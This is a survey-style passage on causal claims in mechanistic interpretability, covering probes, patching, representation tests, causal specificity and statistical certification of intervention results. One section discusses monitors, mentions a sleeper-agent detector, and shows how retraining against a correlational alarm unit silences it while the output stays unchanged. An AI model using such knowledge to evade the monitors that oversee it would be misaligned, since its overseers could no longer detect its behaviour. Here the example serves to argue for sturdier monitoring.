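Joshi and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes a researcher would have to make to estimate it. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that predict the same results under those changes, so a researcher can't distinguish them from those results.

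Suppose someone claims that H2 affects the output of the copied-bit classifier. A suitable estimand is

P(Y = 1 | do(H2 = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(H2 = 0)),

which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A probe on H2 estimates something else, namely how well H2 predicts Y, and its score is perfect. Both results are correct. The mistake is to offer the second as an answer to the first question.

The equivalence class shrinks as the intervention class grows. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetized, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, zeroing H1 or H2 alone can't distinguish the version of the copied-bit classifier that outputs 1 if either unit is 1 from a network that copies X1 directly to its output and ignores both units. Zeroing both together can, because it changes only the first network's output.

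Joshi and colleagues sort common methods by the claims their results support. In the table, a "written description" is a sentence, usually written by another language model, about what activates a feature.

| Method | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple function can read the property from this layer | Whether the model uses the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few features at a time can reconstruct the activations | Whether a different set of features would do as well |
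| Written description of a feature | The description predicts which new texts activate the feature | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Patching or removing a circuit | Changing the circuit changes the behavior on the prompts tested | Whether other circuits can produce the same behavior |
| Steering along a direction | The direction gives some control over the behavior | Whether the model itself computes with that direction |

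They also warn against concluding from a successful patch that a circuit is necessary for a behavior. We can check necessity for a single prompt by removing the circuit and rerunning the network, but necessity isn't always the right thing to look for. In the version of the copied-bit classifier with a backup unit, H1 produced the output in the original run, but it wasn't necessary, because K takes over when we remove H1 and the output stays at 1.

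### Assumptions that papers leave out

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues placed the wording and method of 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's ladder. For about half of the claims, readers could take the wording to imply a higher layer than the method reached. That figure depends on how one interprets ordinary verbs. Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, but a researcher may use it to mean only that a probe can detect the property.

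In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers on the internal mechanisms of networks state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which a measured result would establish a causal claim. For patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu object to papers that report a score, such as the size of a patching effect or the interchange intervention accuracy, as if it made these assumptions unnecessary.

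In the first audit, one person searched the main texts of ten papers selected from research on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false, though three examined how sensitive their results were. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three did so with caveats, and two separated the score from the assumptions. Those two papers, including Makelov and colleagues' on subspace patching, were mainly about how such scores can be misleading.

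In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only their abstracts and details such as titles and venues. They again found no dedicated section, but this adds almost nothing to the first result because no such section could appear in the material they read. They judged that 19 papers used a score in place of an assumption under a strict rule, and 26 did under a looser one. The strict count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching, where researchers have written more about what can go wrong. The coders often disagreed on whether an abstract partly disclosed its assumptions; their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect.

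The first audit is better evidence, though ten selected papers can't show how common the practice is. Lin and Liu's complaint doesn't depend on the counts, because unstated assumptions can turn out to be false. For example, claims about single autoencoder features often assume that the features are the model's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite later experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

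Under one proposal, any paper that makes a causal claim would say so in its abstract, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Economists already follow a similar custom. They still disagree, but readers can see which assumptions to question.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Researchers often say that part of a network represents something, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. That is a stronger claim than saying the two are correlated. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but according to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a state can have high mutual information with something without representing it, in the sense of playing a role that depends on what the state is about.

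Geiger, Harding and Icard take their three conditions for representation (information, use and the possibility of error) from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which includes a test for each. Let h be a pattern of activations and Z the property it may represent.

A probe is enough to test whether h carries information about Z. If L is the probe's average loss in bits (a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions) and H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand, then

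I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half of the sentences have a plural subject, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits guarantees at least 0.8 bits of information.

Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for Z less certain while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. The model's performance must then suffer in the way we would expect from losing Z. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using the subject's number. If it produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has changed the verb's tense but has not affected the model's preference for a singular verb.

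Attributing a particular mistake to a misrepresentation requires an intervention. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. Even if a probe decodes "verb" from the activation, the rejection could have another cause. To test the suggestion, the researcher edits the activation until the probes move toward "noun", while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the misrepresentation helps to explain the mistake.

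Nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding offers these tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. An experiment that covers more probes is less likely to miss a redundant copy of the information.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops the requirement that error be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. That requirement does seem to add little when deciding whether something is a representation, because if a network uses a unit's information, a researcher can usually give that unit a wrong value and watch the output go wrong. It is still worth keeping for the "waltzes" case, where we want to know whether a particular activation caused the error.

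### Making a difference and playing a role

An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate this with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a finch's song, but finches with permanent damage to that region soon recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its immediate effect exaggerates the silenced region's own contribution.

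Comparing several interventions can show what a single one would not. In mice, neurons on both sides of the brain become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Hu and colleagues suggest the same approach for networks, in which researchers state what operation a part performs and then work out which later quantities an intervention should and should not change.

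### Ranking causes that are all real

An output can have many real causes, and some of them explain it better than others. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2010) discusses three ways causal relationships differ: stability, proportionality and specificity.

A relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change, whereas invariance concerns interventions on the cause itself. In the copied-bit classifier, H1 controls the output whatever the value of H2. In Ay and Polani's variant, H1 controls it only when H2 agrees, so the relationship is less stable even though H1 is a cause in both networks. Descriptions at different levels can also differ in stability. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

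Proportionality concerns whether changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect, without irrelevant detail. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who earns over £40,000, and approves an applicant who earns £52,300. The explanation "because she earns £52,300" is true, but it wrongly suggests that £51,000 might not have been enough. The explanation "because she earns over £40,000" is more proportional.

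Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that standards of this kind can favor explanations so general they are nearly empty. An extreme example would be "because hers was one of the applications that the model approves". This matches the output perfectly, but nobody could use it to predict the next decision without running the model. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, reports that many philosophers consider proportionality ill-defined, and uses information theory to make it precise.

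Griffiths and colleagues measure one sense of specificity in bits. Suppose a network rates films from one to four stars, and a unit D determines the rating. If we set D at random, with each of its four values equally likely, the setting provides 2 bits of information about the output. The computer's power switch is also a cause of the output, since no rating appears when it is off. But setting the switch at random provides only 1 bit, so D is the more specific cause.

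This ranking depends on the probabilities we choose. If we set D to "one star" 97% of the time and to each of its other values 1% of the time, D provides only 0.24 bits, and the power switch ranks higher. A researcher might use equal probabilities to study what D could do, and the frequencies on ordinary inputs to study what it usually does.

The measure doesn't capture whether each effect has its own cause. Suppose D had eight values, with two of them producing each rating. Setting D at random would still provide 2 bits, but we could no longer tell from the rating which value D had. Bourrat proposes a second measure for this in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*. It adds the uncertainty about the cause given the effect to the uncertainty about the effect given the cause, so a lower total means greater specificity. The total is 0 bits for the four-valued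 unit and 1 bit for the eight-valued one.

None of these standards can tell a cause from a correlate by itself. They rank relationships that interventions have already shown to be causal.

### How sure can we be of an intervention result?

Researchers often estimate an effect from a few thousand runs and report a single number. They may also check the results as they come in and stop once the number looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee proposes a statistical procedure to deal with this, called certified interventional fidelity:

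1. Declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score from 0 to 1 for each run. The estimand is the average score over both distributions.
2. Draw inputs and interventions at random, and score each run.
3. After every run, update an interval for the true average. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain it, however often the researcher looks.
4. Stop when the whole interval lies above the threshold that the claim requires.

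An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. The simplest formula then gives a margin of about 0.03 for 2,000 runs. Allowing for repeated checks raises it to 0.07.

A better method tests each possible value m of the average by imagining a gambler who bets that the true average is something else. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. If the money does grow twentyfold, the researcher drops m from the interval. Wrong values drop out quickly when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 small, this method reduced the margin after 2,000 runs from 0.07 to about 0.005.

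Asiaee restored a circuit's original activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the preference, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both circuits passed a 95% threshold, so passing doesn't single out one of them as the mechanism.

In another experiment, how often two networks agreed depended heavily on the declared interventions. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, keeping the units whose activations varied most. Each test replaced the activations of randomly chosen remaining units with their values from a second image, in both the original and the smaller network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50%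 chance, they agreed only 69% of the time. The claim that the smaller network is faithful to the original therefore means little unless we know how drastic the interventions are.

The procedure also lets a researcher look for failures by sampling some interventions more often than the declared distribution does. The researcher then gives those runs less weight, so the estimand stays the same.

Asiaee is clear that this solves the problem of estimation but not identification. With enough runs, a researcher could certify near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy for one of the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on random networks. The interval would be correct even though the network does not follow the algorithm.

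### When a correlation is enough

As the sleeper-agent detector showed, a user who only wants to notice when something is wrong may not need a causal explanation.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as a search for causal explanations, which excludes explanations that show only that X changes the probability of Y. They also hold that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system may require a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

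In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues defended the more practical view that researchers should choose measurable tasks that bring them closer to an ultimate goal and judge a method by how well it does on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is little evidence of success in other settings unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. They cite probes that were built on autoencoder features and stopped working when the data changed.

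A monitor needs a correlation that lasts, and its users can check for one by observation, on inputs like those it will be used on. So this warning, though fair, doesn't show that a monitor has to be causal. Joshi and colleagues also set weaker requirements for some uses than for others. Sorting inputs into two classes requires only that the recovered variables keep the classes separable. Steering requires the right group of directions, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variable.

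Correlation stops being enough when someone acts on the signal itself. Suppose an engineer uses H2 as an alarm that goes off whenever the copied-bit classifier outputs 1. A developer then retrains the network to set off fewer alarms, and training results in the easy solution of keeping H2 at 0. The alarm stops, but the output is the same as before. An alarm on H1 would be harder to silence this way, because forcing H1 to 0 also changes the output. On the practical view, causal evidence is therefore preferable for any signal that people plan to train against or that an attacker could reach.

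### Evidence for and against each kind of claim

In the table, V is an input or an internal part of the network, and Z is a property of the input.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| V predicts the output | Knowing V improves predictions on new inputs from the stated population | Knowing V doesn't improve them |
| A linear probe can read Z from this layer | A linear probe is accurate on new inputs, and much less accurate when trained on random labels | With ample data, no linear probe beats guessing |
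| Changing V changes the output | The output changes when a researcher sets V and interferes with nothing else | The output stays the same for every setting in the intervention class |
| The behavior requires V | The behavior disappears whenever a researcher removes V | The behavior continues without V, for example through a backup |
| The model ordinarily works through V | V has its effect while later activity stays within its ordinary patterns | The effect disappears when a researcher switches off pathways that are silent on ordinary inputs |
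| V represents Z | V carries information about Z, and blurring or correcting that information changes performance as expected | Removing all of V's information about Z leaves performance on the task unchanged |
| The network follows a certain algorithm | Swaps give the predicted outputs on new inputs, and the same kind of map fails on an untrained network | Swaps give other outputs under every alignment map that the claim allows |
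| V is a more specific cause than W | Setting V provides more bits about the output than setting W, under stated distributions | Setting V provides no more bits than setting W |
| An average score is at least 90% | An interval that allows for repeated checks lies wholly above 90% | The interval lies wholly below 90% |
| Changing a feature in the world would change the decision | In a trial, people who change the feature get different decisions | Their decisions are no different from those of people who don't change it |
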